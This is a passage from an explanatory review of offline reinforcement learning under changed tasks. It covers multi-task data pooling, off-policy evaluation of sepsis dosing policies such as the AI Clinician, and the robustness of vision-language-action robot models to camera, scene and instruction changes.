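The reach is how far PLATO pushes the estimates outwards, and L is how fast the return can change as z changes. The bound applies only to new tasks within that reach, and nobody knows L in advance. The bound also loosens as the reach grows, so it doesn't show that pushing further makes the policy better. Jeong and colleagues describe the guarantees as "local rather than universal" and advise combining them with safeguards that operate while the system runs.

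In a task where a robot arm had to reach a position, PLATO succeeded 60% of the time on training goals and 53% of the time on goals just outside the training range. For goals at almost twice the training radius, no method tested succeeded more than 10% of the time.

PLATO assumes that new tasks lie further out than the old ones, but a new task can also fall in a gap between old ones. When the researchers trained the ant on distant goals and tested it on nearer ones, pushing the estimates in random directions worked better than pushing them outwards. The models' disagreement did not reveal this problem, because it rose outwards but stayed flat towards the middle. Jeong and colleagues conclude that someone who knows the field must rule out such gaps beforehand.

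The weight w may also offer less protection than its formula suggests. For unseen friction values on the hopper, the average disagreement was 0.00088. With λ at 5, the setting for that task, w would be 0.996, which is almost full trust. However, removing the weight lowered the scores in all six environments where the researchers tested this, so disagreement may be higher during the imagined steps.

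### Pooling records across tasks

When each task has few records of its own, researchers may want to train a policy on the records from all tasks together. In 2021, Yu, Kumar and colleagues tested this in *Conservative Data Sharing for Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning* with a simulated two-legged robot that had to run forwards, run backwards or jump. They told the policy which task it faced. To reuse a record of running as training data for jumping, they recalculated its reward with the formula for jumping.

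Pooling the data from all three tasks raised the average return from 285 to 748 when the records for each task were mediocre. But pooling lowered the return for jumping from 1,575 to 885 when the data held 5,000 expert steps of jumping and more than 25 times as many steps of weaker running. The training method, conservative Q-learning, keeps a policy close to its data, and most of the pooled data showed a robot running.

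Yu and colleagues therefore add a record to another task only if its conservatively estimated value for that task is high compared with the values of the task's own records. This selective pooling raised the jumping score back to 1,418. The average score over the three tasks was 1,014, compared with 781 with full pooling and 927 without pooling. On four tasks that involved opening and closing a door or drawer, the success rate was 33% without pooling, 59% with full pooling and 70% with selective pooling.

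The method needs a formula for each task's reward, and it assumes that actions have the same effects in every task. It could combine records from hospitals that pursue different goals, such as survival to discharge and survival at 90 days, if the charts contain both outcomes. Combining records from hospitals that chart different norepinephrine formulations would not be safe, because the same recorded dose has different effects at different hospitals.

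### Cloning and offline reinforcement learning on new tasks

A simpler alternative is to clone the recorded behaviour across many tasks and hope that it carries over to new ones. Mediratta and colleagues compared behaviour cloning with offline reinforcement learning by training policies on several tasks and testing them on similar new ones. Cloning did better, even when the recorded behaviour was suboptimal and reinforcement learning should in theory have been able to improve on it. This may be because a cloned policy needs only its choice of actions to carry over, while offline reinforcement learning also relies on its value estimates.

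In a bachelor's thesis, *Multi-task Offline Reinforcement Learning with CQL*, Lipinskas (2024) tried to reproduce the finding in a small grid world of four rooms. Policies trained on 40 layouts and then had to reach a goal in 40 others. Cloning and conservative Q-learning performed about equally well overall. With expert records, cloning was slightly ahead on the new layouts, but within the margin of error. More varied records helped both methods generalise. This is weak evidence against the original result, because a grid world with three actions may be too simple to show a difference between the methods.

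Pong and colleagues' experiments are consistent with the original finding. Before any practice, the offline methods they tested generally did no better than a clone that also received a task estimate, even though the data were poor enough to leave plenty of room for improvement. In the robot-arm data, for example, only 46% of attempts succeeded. Their own method clearly outperformed the clone only after it had practised.

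## Treatment policies in healthcare

Researchers can't train a dosing policy by trial and error on patients, so they use off-policy evaluation to estimate its value from the records of people whom clinicians treated, often with doses different from those the policy would choose. If the estimate is too high, the error may go unnoticed until the policy is in use on a ward.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known policy of this kind is the AI Clinician, which recommends fluid and vasopressor doses for sepsis. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues developed it from 17,083 intensive-care admissions at one American teaching hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 hospitals in a separate database (*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, 2018).

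Each record covered up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis and included 48 variables for each four-hour step. The AI Clinician used 25 dose combinations, as did Sun and Tang's later study, but its top fluid level began at about half a litre per step, compared with two litres in theirs. Doses of 600 millilitres and three litres therefore fell in the same level. The reward was 100 for survival and −100 for death.

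The researchers sorted similar patient conditions into groups, treated each group as one state and calculated the best dose for it. They repeated this with 500 different groupings. They then chose the policy with the highest lower confidence limit on patients held back from training, which favours a policy with a solid estimate over one with a high but uncertain one. The second database was important because the best of 500 estimates is likely to be partly due to luck.

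On that database, the median estimate was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the clinicians. If we ignore discounting, these values correspond to survival rates of about 92% and 78%, which would mean nearly two-thirds fewer deaths under the AI Clinician. The policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the clinicians gave. Patients would have received vasopressor 30% of the time instead of 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones and rose as the gap widened.

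The second finding is weak evidence because confounding by severity could produce the same pattern. Very ill patients often need unusual doses, which are likely to be far from any recommendation.

The size of the estimated benefit is also hard to reconcile with trials. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) reviews two randomised trials that compared smaller with larger fluid volumes and found no difference in mortality. One combined less fluid with earlier vasopressors, which is broadly what the AI Clinician recommends. Both trials tested one strategy for all patients, and a policy that adjusts doses to each patient could do better. A third trial, which gave fluid only to patients who responded to it, shortened time on organ support. But cutting deaths by two-thirds would be a far larger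 effect than any of these trials found.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, objected that four-hour steps may hide rapid changes in a patient's condition. When Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, rebuilt the dataset, they found that one of the input variables describing the patient was the fluid given in the same four hours. This fluid is part of the action the policy is supposed to choose, and they removed it from the inputs.

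Komorowski and colleagues had themselves pointed out that the policy received some laboratory results before clinicians would have had them, and they called for prospective trials. After several reviews of their work appeared, they explained the system in more detail in a 2019 working paper, *Understanding the artificial intelligence clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. More explanation can't settle whether the estimate of 84.5 is right, because that depends on the method that produced it.

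### Estimating a policy's value from other people's decisions

The AI Clinician's estimate came from a form of importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose recorded treatment resembles what the new policy would have done. Patient i's weight is

wᵢ = product over all steps of π(a | s) / π_b(a | s)

where π is the new policy, π_b is the behaviour policy, and a and s are the recorded action and state at each step. Nobody wrote down the clinicians' probabilities, so π_b is itself an estimate. If Gᵢ is the patient's return and n the number of patients, the ordinary and weighted estimates are

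ordinary = (w₁G₁ + … + wₙGₙ) / n

weighted = (w₁G₁ + … + wₙGₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

Suppose clinicians give a high dose to one patient in five, and we want to evaluate a policy that always gives it. Each high-dose patient has a weight of 1 / 0.2 = 5, and everyone else has a weight of 0. In a sample of 100 patients, 25 happen to get the high dose and 21 of them survive. The ordinary estimate divides by the number of patients, which gives 5 × 21 / 100, an impossible survival rate of 105%. The weighted estimate divides by the total weight, 125, and gives 84%, the actual survival rate among the 25 high-dose patients.

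The weighted form is much more stable, but it can mislead when few patients match. If only one matches, the estimate is that patient's outcome.

Another approach, the direct method, trains a model Q̂ to predict the value of each action and averages its predictions for the actions that the policy would choose. This method uses every record, but its estimate is wrong whenever the model is wrong, and the model may overvalue untried actions.

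Doubly robust estimation combines the two. It starts from the model's prediction and corrects it with the recorded outcomes, working backwards from the last step:

V_DR(t) = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ × [rₜ + γ × V_DR(t + 1) − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)]

V̂(sₜ) is the model's value for the state under the new policy, and ρₜ is the ratio π / π_b at that step alone. In the example, suppose the model predicts 80% survival with the high dose, which is 20 survivors among the 25 patients. There were 21. The extra survivor has a weight of 5, which adds 5 / 100 to the prediction and raises it to 85%.

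The estimate is sound if either the model or the weights are right, because the corrections average out to zero when the model is right and remove the model's error when the weights are right. It is not sound if both are wrong, and a hidden confounder can make both wrong at once. In Rhee's stroke registry, much of the apparent gain disappeared after an adjustment for how ill patients were.

### How quickly the matching patients run out

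These methods need patients whose treatment at every step was roughly what the policy would have given them. Suppose a policy always picks one particular dose in each state, and clinicians choose the same dose half the time. Half the patients still match after one step, but only 0.5¹⁰, or one in 1,024, match after ten, which leaves about 20 patients out of 20,000.

| How often clinicians choose the policy's dose | Matching patients after 10 steps | After 20 steps |
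|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6,974 | 2,432 |
| 70% | 565 | 16 |
| 50% | 20 | 0.02 |

If 80% of the 20 patients whose treatment matched the policy survive, the 95% margin of error is about 18 percentage points. With 20 steps, it would take about a million patients to expect a single match. The evaluation therefore works best when a policy hardly differs from current practice, so it is least reliable for policies that promise a large improvement. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) names this as one of the main obstacles to using offline reinforcement learning in medicine.

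The calculation assumes that agreement is equally likely for every patient. In practice, agreement is concentrated in certain patients, such as those who need neither drug. More patients therefore match than the calculation predicts, but their records may be the least useful for learning about dosing.

To use more of the data, Sun and Tang evaluate a softened policy that follows the learned choice 90% of the time and imitates the clinicians otherwise. A step where the clinician's dose differed from the learned choice multiplies the patient's weight in the estimate by 0.1 instead of 0. Sun and Tang also cap the weights so that no patient can dominate. Both measures make the estimate steadier, but it no longer applies exactly to the policy a hospital would use.

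To show how much data remains, they report the effective sample size:

ESS = (w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²)

The effective sample size (ESS) of 100 patients is 100 if they have equal weights and close to 1 if one patient has nearly all the weight. Sun and Tang trained policies with time steps of one, two, four and eight hours and evaluated them on about 2,760 intensive-care stays. The table shows results for policies tested at the step length they were trained on, using a fixed estimate of the clinicians' behaviour. The score is the estimated survival rate in per cent, and the clinicians' score was 94.1.

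| Time step | Effective sample size | Score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 48 | 95.8 (93.5–97.9) |
| 2 hours | 81 | 95.2 (92.6–97.1) |
| 4 hours | 162 | 94.9 (92.5–96.7) |
| 8 hours | 306 | 94.1 (92.0–95.7) |

All four intervals include the clinicians' score, so none of these policies is clearly better than the clinicians. Shorter steps leave less data because they give the policy more chances to differ from the clinicians. Sun and Tang still judge one-hour and two-hour steps the best overall, because policies trained with them also did well when tested on data with other step lengths.

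During model selection, the estimates approached 100 as the effective sample size shrank. This is expected when 94% of patients survive, because ten randomly chosen patients will all be survivors more than half the time. A researcher who picks the policy with the highest estimate may therefore pick the one with the least evidence behind it. Sun and Tang guarded against this by requiring a minimum effective sample size, but they had to set the threshold by hand. They also warn that their policies' doses differ substantially from the clinicians' doses, which may limit the policies' clinical use.

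### When random dosing scores above the clinicians

A simple check on an estimator is to give it a policy that should do badly. Luo and colleagues did this on a large scale with sepsis records from the database behind the AI Clinician. They compared ten policies:

- five naive ones, namely random doses, no drugs, maximum doses, an alternating rule and a rule called "weight"
- a behaviour clone
- four policies from offline reinforcement learning, namely a deep Q-network (DQN), conservative Q-learning (CQL), implicit Q-learning (IQL) and batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which considers only actions similar to the recorded ones

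They used nine metrics. Two measured how far the doses were from the clinicians', two measured how often the dose levels agreed, and five estimated the policy's value, using four versions of weighted importance sampling and one doubly robust estimator. They applied the metrics to the whole test set and to 12 subgroups of patients, with three reward designs. For ten policies, this gave 3,510 combinations, and five training runs of each gave 17,550 evaluations.

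One reward depended only on survival. Another combined survival with changes in organ function and in lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. The third used NEWS2, a British early-warning score. It subtracted points at each step for a high risk of death, and one more point if the patient died. The best possible return under this reward is therefore 0. The clinicians' return on the whole test set was −4.39.

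| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | The same with bootstrapping | Doubly robust | Agreement with clinicians (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random doses | −3.84 | −4.40 | −0.35 | 0.20 |
| No drugs | −4.58 | −5.76 | −1.55 | 0.20 |
| Maximum doses | −4.62 | −4.81 | −0.19 | 0.02 |
| Alternating rule | −4.58 | −5.43 | −0.54 | 0.20 |
| "Weight" rule | −3.78 | −4.73 | −0.30 | 0.00 |
| Behaviour clone | −4.22 | −4.62 | −0.36 | 0.31 |
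| DQN | −3.79 | −3.88 | −0.14 | 0.06 |
| CQL | −4.10 | −4.48 | −0.71 | 0.33 |
| IQL | −5.83 | −5.31 | −0.51 | 0.34 |
| BCQ | −4.58 | −5.41 | −1.54 | 0.23 |

Weighted importance sampling ranked random dosing above the clinicians, the clone and three of the four reinforcement learning policies. Luo and colleagues expect trained clinicians to do better than any naive rule, so when an estimator ranks such a rule above the clinicians, they take it as a sign that the estimator may be unreliable.

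The rest of the table supports this reading. The "weight" rule, whose doses almost never matched the clinicians', has the highest score in the first column. DQN came next, although it agreed with the clinicians far less than the other learned policies and has no safeguard against overvaluing untried doses. Three different policies all scored −4.58, perhaps because the same few patients had nearly all the weight in each estimate. With bootstrapping, which repeats the calculation on resampled patients, random dosing scored just below the clinicians.

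The doubly robust estimates are even stranger, because a policy that gives every patient the maximum dose of both drugs ranks second among the ten. The clone should score about the same as the clinicians it copies, roughly −4.39, but its estimate is −0.36. Luo and colleagues attribute such results to simultaneous errors in both parts of the estimator.

They traced part of the problem to the model used to estimate the clinicians' behaviour. A patient gets a large weight when the recorded doses were improbable, and the model was least accurate for improbable doses, so the patients who counted most often had the least reliable weights. A standard correction for overconfident models made the largest weights even larger, and some naive rules still scored higher than the clinicians afterwards.

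The ranking also depended on the reward. With the early-warning reward, DQN came first most often. With the survival reward, conservative Q-learning came first most often, and learned policies generally beat the naive ones. With the organ-function reward, the clone came first more often than any reinforcement learning policy.

Luo and colleagues still see promise for certain patients. Among those whose risk fell quickly but fluctuated a lot, conservative Q-learning scored −1.90, compared with −3.41 for the clinicians. Its doses were also mostly closer to the clinicians' doses than the clone's were. However, random dosing also scored above the clinicians in this subgroup, at −3.14, so the same doubt about the estimator applies.

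Reward design is still disputed in newer studies. *ABC'S of AI*, a clinicians' guide to reading such research, examines OVISS, a 2025 study of when to start vasopressin, another vasopressor, in septic shock. The study's reward subtracted 20 points for a death and added one point for reducing the norepinephrine dose, so 20 reductions would offset the penalty for a death before discounting. The guide warns that such small rewards can add up and distort the policy.

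### What fixed time steps do to the records

All these estimates also assume that the records show events in the order they happened. Hospital staff measure and treat patients at irregular times, but researchers usually group the data into equal time steps. If a step runs from noon to four o'clock and a doctor starts a vasopressor at one, the average blood pressure for that step includes the drug's effect. A policy that learns to choose the dose from this average relies on information that won't be available when the dose has to be chosen.

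*Off by a beat*, a 2026 paper by Tang, Yao and colleagues, examines this problem in sepsis treatment. The remedy is to pair each treatment with measurements from the step before it, as Sun and Tang do with their data. But according to *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026), this remedy has its own drawback.

Suppose a nurse measures a high blood glucose at 12:20 and raises the insulin dose at 12:34. With four-hour steps and the remedy applied, the policy's input shows the normal glucose from the morning, then the higher insulin dose, then the high glucose. This order makes the high reading look like a result of the dose increase that it prompted.

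Frost and colleagues studied the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions. They found 39,342 cases in which staff raised the dose after a high glucose reading, typically 14 minutes later, and 2,049 in which staff reduced or stopped it after a low one, typically eight minutes later. Grouping the data into fixed time steps made the dose change appear to come before the reading in more than 70% of cases, and longer steps reversed the order more often. Two events 14 minutes apart fall in the same one-hour step about 77% of the time and in the same four-hour step about 94% of the time. Averaging the readings also hid many that were dangerously high or low.

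To measure this harm, the researchers ran a trial on 30 virtual patients in a diabetes simulator that American regulators accept in place of animal tests. They used 18 patients for training, six for validation and six for the final test. A controller trained by trial and error acted as a competent but imperfect clinician. It made decisions at random intervals of ten minutes to two hours, and its records formed the dataset.

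Frost and colleagues then trained policies by behaviour cloning, implicit Q-learning and conservative Q-learning on four versions of these records. One kept the original timing, one had a separate decision every ten minutes, and the other two used two-hour and four-hour steps. They repeated each training run 50 times and tested the resulting policies on the virtual patients.

The two forms of Q-learning did substantially better than the simulated clinician when they learned from the original timing. Results got worse with ten-minute decisions and kept getting worse as the steps lengthened to two hours and then four hours, the usual choice in sepsis research. All policies trained on four-hour steps did worse than the simulated clinician, and up to 60% worse than those trained on the original timing. Nearly all runs of the clones trained on fixed two-hour or four-hour steps ended early because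 the patient's glucose reached an extreme level.

Off-policy evaluation did not reveal the problem. When the researchers used a direct method on the two-hour and four-hour data, they got estimates 1.5 to 3 times the simulated clinician's score for policies that actually did no better than the clinician. The evaluation data had the same distortions as the training data, so the policy's mistakes looked like good decisions. With the original timing, the estimates were reasonably accurate.

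The 60% comes from a simulator and is not an estimate of how much real policies lose. The simulated clinician's timing was random, whereas real staff check a deteriorating patient more often. The policies also had only four inputs. But 43 of the 50 healthcare studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed had resampled their data, so the problem may be widespread. They propose keeping the real intervals and discounting by elapsed time, which makes the learning target r + γ^Δt × V(s′), where Δt is the time until the next decision.

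### A new hospital, protocol or mix of patients

Even a perfect estimate from old records describes a policy's value only in the setting where those records were collected. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026), a review of the field, sets out six levels of evidence, each dependent on the ones before it.

| Level | Question | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the decision problem make clinical sense? | Review of states, actions and rewards by the people affected |
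| Identification | Can the records support the comparison? | Checks of coverage, confounding and timing |
| Estimation | Does the policy seem to improve outcomes? | Several estimators, with uncertainty and simple baselines |
| Stress testing | Does the benefit survive plausible changes? | Subgroups, changed conditions and worst cases |
| Prospective study | Does it help in daily work? | Silent trials, randomised trials or a controlled introduction |
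| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last? | Monitoring and repeated review |

Unlike many studies, the AI Clinician was also tested on a second database, and the two groups of patients differed. At the teaching hospital, sepsis was the main diagnosis for 34% of patients and hospital mortality was 11.3%. At the 128 hospitals, the figures were 52% and 16.4%. But the second test still relied on the treatments that clinicians at those hospitals had given.

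Zhao distinguishes this from testing whether a policy remains accurate in the states its own decisions lead to, which is harder because those states may be rare at both hospitals. Zhao therefore treats the distance between a policy and past practice as a measure of how much of a proposed treatment remains untested.

Hospitals also differ in their protocols, sometimes for the same action that a policy controls. SEP-1, a national quality measure in the United States, calls for 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight in certain sepsis patients. That is 2.1 litres for a 70-kilogram patient, which would fall in Sun and Tang's top fluid level if given within four hours. Nguyen and colleagues report that hospitals comply with all the SEP-1 requirements in about 49% of cases on average, with wide variation. Where staff follow the fluid rule strictly, the records will contain few comparable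 patients who got less, so a policy that recommends less would have almost no support in the data.

The same difference makes local evaluation harder. If a change of protocol reduces clinicians' agreement with a policy from 50% to 30% per step, the expected number of patients whose treatment matches the policy for all ten steps falls from 20 in 20,000 to 0.1. Hospitals with unusual practices may therefore have the least suitable records for evaluating a policy, even though they most need to evaluate it locally.

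The meaning of the data can change too. SEP-1 counts its deadlines from the moment sepsis began, but in a study of three hospitals, reviewers agreed on that moment in only 36% of cases. Researchers also align patient records to an estimated onset, using a different definition from SEP-1's. If two hospitals record the signs of infection differently, the same point in their aligned records may correspond to different stages of the illness.

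Zhao recommends testing policies on separate hospitals and later years, because a random split of one dataset hides such differences. Stress tests should also vary staffing, resources and the available treatments, within limits that hospitals have seen or might plausibly see. If the worst case tested leaves out the change that really happens, the policy will seem safer than it is. A robust policy for the parcel depot would have the same problem if its range of shifts were too narrow.

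A stress test can also expose a fault without new patients. In an American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) conference paper, Ren and Liao examined how learned policies respond when lactate rises, which usually means a patient is getting worse. One policy, MedDT, lowered the vasopressor dose, contrary to treatment guidelines. Clinicians must agree on which way the dose should change for such a test to work, but they don't need to estimate survival.

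Clinicians may accept, delay, modify or ignore a treatment policy's recommendations, so the treatment patients receive depends on both the policy and the staff. Staff at another hospital may use the same software differently. Once a policy is in use, its recommendations also affect the records that later versions learn from.

### What researchers have tested on patients

Very few learned treatment policies have reached a prospective trial. Among the 50 studies from 2016 to 2026 that Frost and colleagues reviewed, three tested a policy on people, two used a simulator, and 45 relied only on old records.

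The three trials dealt with blood-sugar control in type 2 diabetes, deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, and a digital therapy for incontinence after prostate surgery. The diabetes study was a proof-of-concept trial and the incontinence study a pilot. The trials show that researchers can use policies learned from records to treat patients, but not that such policies improve survival, and none concerned sepsis. Nguyen and colleagues describe most of the evidence on fluid treatment in sepsis as retrospective and useful mainly for suggesting hypotheses.

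More experimental evidence exists outside the offline setting. Zhao cites a study of automated anaesthesia in human volunteers and a series of trials of health apps. Many of the app trials are micro-randomised, meaning the app repeatedly decides at random whether to send each person a prompt. This is acceptable because an unhelpful message does little harm. However, these trials often measure an immediate response, such as taking a walk, rather than lasting health.

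Some sepsis software has also improved care in hospitals, but it raises alarms and does not choose doses. In one study of five emergency departments, automated monitoring combined with nurses and remote consultations raised compliance with SEP-1, a measure of sepsis care, from 68.4% to 78.3%. This is evidence for earlier recognition and better organisation, but we can infer little from it about whether a learned dosing policy is safe.

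Zhao suggests moving in stages towards a trial. In a silent trial, the policy receives live data and produces recommendations that nobody sees. Researchers can then check whether the inputs arrive on time and how often the policy disagrees with the staff, but they can't observe what its doses would have done. To find that out, they have to give the doses to patients, first under close supervision and eventually in a randomised comparison.

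If the AI Clinician really raised survival from 78% to 92%, as estimated, a trial with about 100 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. Detecting a smaller benefit, such as a fall in mortality from 16% to 14%, would take about 5,000 patients in each group.

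## Robot skills in changed scenes

Researchers can test a robot's policy in a changed scene by moving the camera, running the policy and counting how often it succeeds. Evidence about changed tasks is therefore more direct in robotics than in medicine, although most of the robotics evidence comes from simulators.

### From demonstrations to movements

A person usually teaches a robot arm by steering it through a task many times while a computer records the camera images and the movements. Many robots now learn from such records with vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The training is still behaviour cloning, on a very large scale. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one of these models, OpenVLA, which builds on a model that already handles images and text. Its developers trained it to reproduce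 more than 970,000 recorded runs by several types of robot, then trained it further on demonstrations of particular tasks. It divides each dimension of a movement into 256 steps and predicts the next movement much as a language model predicts the next word. Newer models, such as π0, generate a short sequence of continuous movements at once.

A new kitchen can differ from the one in the demonstrations in several ways. Moving the camera or the cups changes the situations the robot encounters. A heavier pan or a slower connection to the motors changes the dynamics, and a request for a task missing from the demonstrations changes the goal. A different robot body also changes the available actions, so developers may have to retrain part of the model. UniVLA, for example, needs an extra component that converts its output into each robot's commands.

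The most widely used test of these models is LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, except for shifts in the objects' positions that are too small to see. A score above 90% is therefore weak evidence that a model will work in a changed scene.

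### Changing one thing at a time

Fei and colleagues tested ten models trained on the LIBERO tasks, changing one aspect of the scenes at a time. The table shows the success rates. Four of the models are closely related, so the averages describe these ten better than the whole field.

| What changed | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.6% | 76.5% | 97.6% |
| Camera position, angle or field of view | 28.5% | 0.3% | 66.4% |
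| Starting pose of the arm | 30.5% | 4.1% | 50.3% |
| Blur and other image noise | 50.8% | 12.2% | 79.4% |
| Layout of the objects | 60.9% | 31.6% | 77.1% |
| Lighting | 61.0% | 4.4% | 91.6% |
| Wording of the instruction | 65.3% | 26.8% | 83.6% |
| Background | 67.5% | 14.5% | 92.5% |

Changes to the camera and to the arm's starting pose hurt performance the most. Both alter the relation between what the camera shows and the movement needed to reach the object. Some of the camera changes were large, however, and placed the camera twice as far away or swung it around the scene by up to 75 degrees.

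A camera on the robot's wrist helps when the room camera is moved, because it travels with the arm and keeps a close view of the gripper and the object. In that situation, OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, succeeded 59.7% of the time, while a version without the wrist camera succeeded 16.8% of the time. In *RoboLab* (2026), another simulated benchmark, policies worked fairly well with a moved external camera but mostly succeeded only when the wrist camera was close to its usual position. Changes in lighting had little effect, with success rates of 90–100%.

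Five of the models that Fei and colleagues tested did about as well with extra objects on the table, but worse when the target object was moved. Zhou and colleagues found that OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded once the object was more than 0.2 simulator units from its place in the demonstrations, and that the newer π0.5 failed completely beyond about 0.4. The arm still went to the original place, and it closed its gripper there even when the researchers had removed the object altogether.

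More varied training helps mainly with the kinds of change it includes. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 further runs with varied cameras, lighting, backgrounds, instruction wording, image noise and extra objects. Success with a changed camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, though the new training angles were only 5 degrees away from the test angles. The further runs did not vary the arm's starting pose, and success with a changed pose rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

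Newer models do better. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that the model ABot-M0 scored 96.75% on the ordinary LIBERO tasks and, without extra training, 80.03% on the 10,030 changed tasks of LIBERO-Plus. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes a model that expresses movements relative to the camera's view instead of in fixed room coordinates. This model scored 69.7% with a changed camera and 66.0% with a changed starting pose.

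A wider test, *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), still found large losses when it exposed seven models to 22 kinds of change at three strengths. The models' average success rates fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. Blocking part of the camera's view was worst, leaving the models with about a third of their normal success. Errors in the gripper's reported position left them with 39% of normal success, and delayed commands left them with 48%. A delay changes the dynamics, so the robot can see everything correctly and still move too late.

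The strength of a change can matter as much as its kind. π0.5 kept 67% of its normal success with mild motion blur, 36% with medium blur and 0.5% with strong blur, so a test with only mild blur would have been misleading. Fei and colleagues also found that two changes together reduced success more than their separate effects would suggest, and a new home is likely to differ in several ways at once.

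### When the scene overrides the instruction

Rewording the instruction did relatively little harm in the first table. This could mean that the models understand language well, or that they hardly need the instruction. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this in LIBERO scenes. One experiment deleted the instruction, and another asked for a different task that was possible in the same scene.

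| Model | Success, normal instruction | Success, no instruction | New request: did the requested task | New request: did the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

OpenVLA-OFT did well without an instruction because the scene usually shows which task to do. But on ten tasks that share one scene, removing the instruction cut its success from 97.9% to 10.0%, the score a robot would get by always doing the same one of the ten. When the researchers asked for something new, all three models did the old task far more often than the requested one. Removing the old target object from one group of scenes raised average success on new requests from 20% to 40%.

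In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found the same behaviour on real robots. In six scenes, they asked for a different object that was visible and within reach. π0.5 picked up the requested object 5.8% of the time and the original one 74.2% of the time. For another model, GR00T N1.7, the figures were 3.3% and 90.8%.

In simulated scenes with six objects each, the four tested models went for the requested object in 0.5% to 13.0% of trials, which is worse than the roughly 17% expected from choosing an object at random. They would still easily beat a policy that issues random motor commands, because it would hardly ever pick anything up.

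The cause resembles that of the parcel robot's mistakes. In the demonstrations, each scene nearly always appeared with the same task, so the scene reliably indicated the task. *APT* (2026) also notes that a demonstration contains many images and movements but only one instruction. A model can therefore fit the data well while almost ignoring the words. In *LangForce* (2026), a model trained without instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time on 24 tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of model with instructions.

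The instruction does reach the network, however. Jiang and colleagues could identify the requested object from the models' internal activity with a linear classifier. When they replaced the instruction with a random sentence, π0.5's success on the tasks that share one scene fell from 98.0% to 11.7%. Chen and colleagues found that even the mildest form of competing content in the instruction reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success almost to zero. An unfamiliar instruction can therefore disrupt a robot's movements without redirecting them to the right object.

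*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes the opposite shortcut, in which a model responds to an instruction by repeating a familiar movement or going to a familiar location, despite what the camera shows. A robot arm that reaches for where an object used to be could be relying on either shortcut.

To give the instruction more influence, Fang and colleagues calculate each movement twice, with and without the instruction, and exaggerate the difference:

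action = action without instruction + ω × (action with instruction − action without instruction)

If the arm would move 10 centimetres to the left without an instruction and 8 with one, the instruction shifts the movement 2 centimetres to the right. With ω at 3, the method triples that shift to 6 centimetres, so the arm moves only 4 to the left. When a separately trained model predicted the movement without an instruction, the method raised π0.5's success on new requests from 13.2% to 21.7%, but the robot still did the old task 36.2% of the time. On real robots, success rose by an average of 17.2 percentage points.

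### Tests on real robots

Real-robot tests are usually much smaller than simulated ones. *X2Real* (2026) explains that every trial needs a robot and often a person to set up the scene, watch for danger and judge the result. Findings from simulation are therefore often only partly tested on real robots.

Camera changes affect real robots too, but how much depends on the task. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports tests from a camera position missing from the training data. A policy trained on several other camera positions placed headphones on a stand in only 5 of 30 attempts. Training it to choose consistent movements across views raised this to 14 of 30, and with the same method the robot closed a laptop lid in all 30 attempts. The headphones needed precise alignment, and depth was hard to judge from the new angle. With 30 attempts,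 the margin of error is up to about 17 percentage points either way.

*Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (2025) had a person walk around with the camera while the robot worked. Its method succeeded 43% of the time on average across simulated and real tasks, 15.6% less than with a fixed camera.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) used a video-generating model to predict how well a Google policy would perform in changed scenes, then checked the predictions on real robots. Extra objects reduced performance the least, a new background reduced it more, and a new target object reduced it the most. In the generated videos, the robot often moved toward a more familiar object when the instruction named an unfamiliar one.

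Some real-world evidence is more encouraging. *RoboArena* (2025) compared policies at several institutions and lists their ability to work with varied viewpoints, lighting and backgrounds as a main strength. They had more trouble with precise alignment, tasks with several steps, and recognising an object's type or colour. These policies seem to handle varied viewpoints better than those in the simulated camera tests, perhaps because training in many different places had exposed them to similar viewpoints, whereas the standard LIBERO demonstrations use a fixed camera.

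### From a failed task to physical harm

A memorised movement is a safety problem because the robot keeps its skill while pursuing the wrong goal, like the character in CoinRun that ran past the coin. A robot that has lost its skill may stall or fumble, and people nearby can see that something is wrong. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the instruction with "xxx", the arm still carried out the trained task without pausing. At home, a robot that had learned to pick up a knife from a certain counter might do so when asked for a cup. If a person's hand were where a bottle used to stand, the gripper might close on the hand at its normal speed and force.

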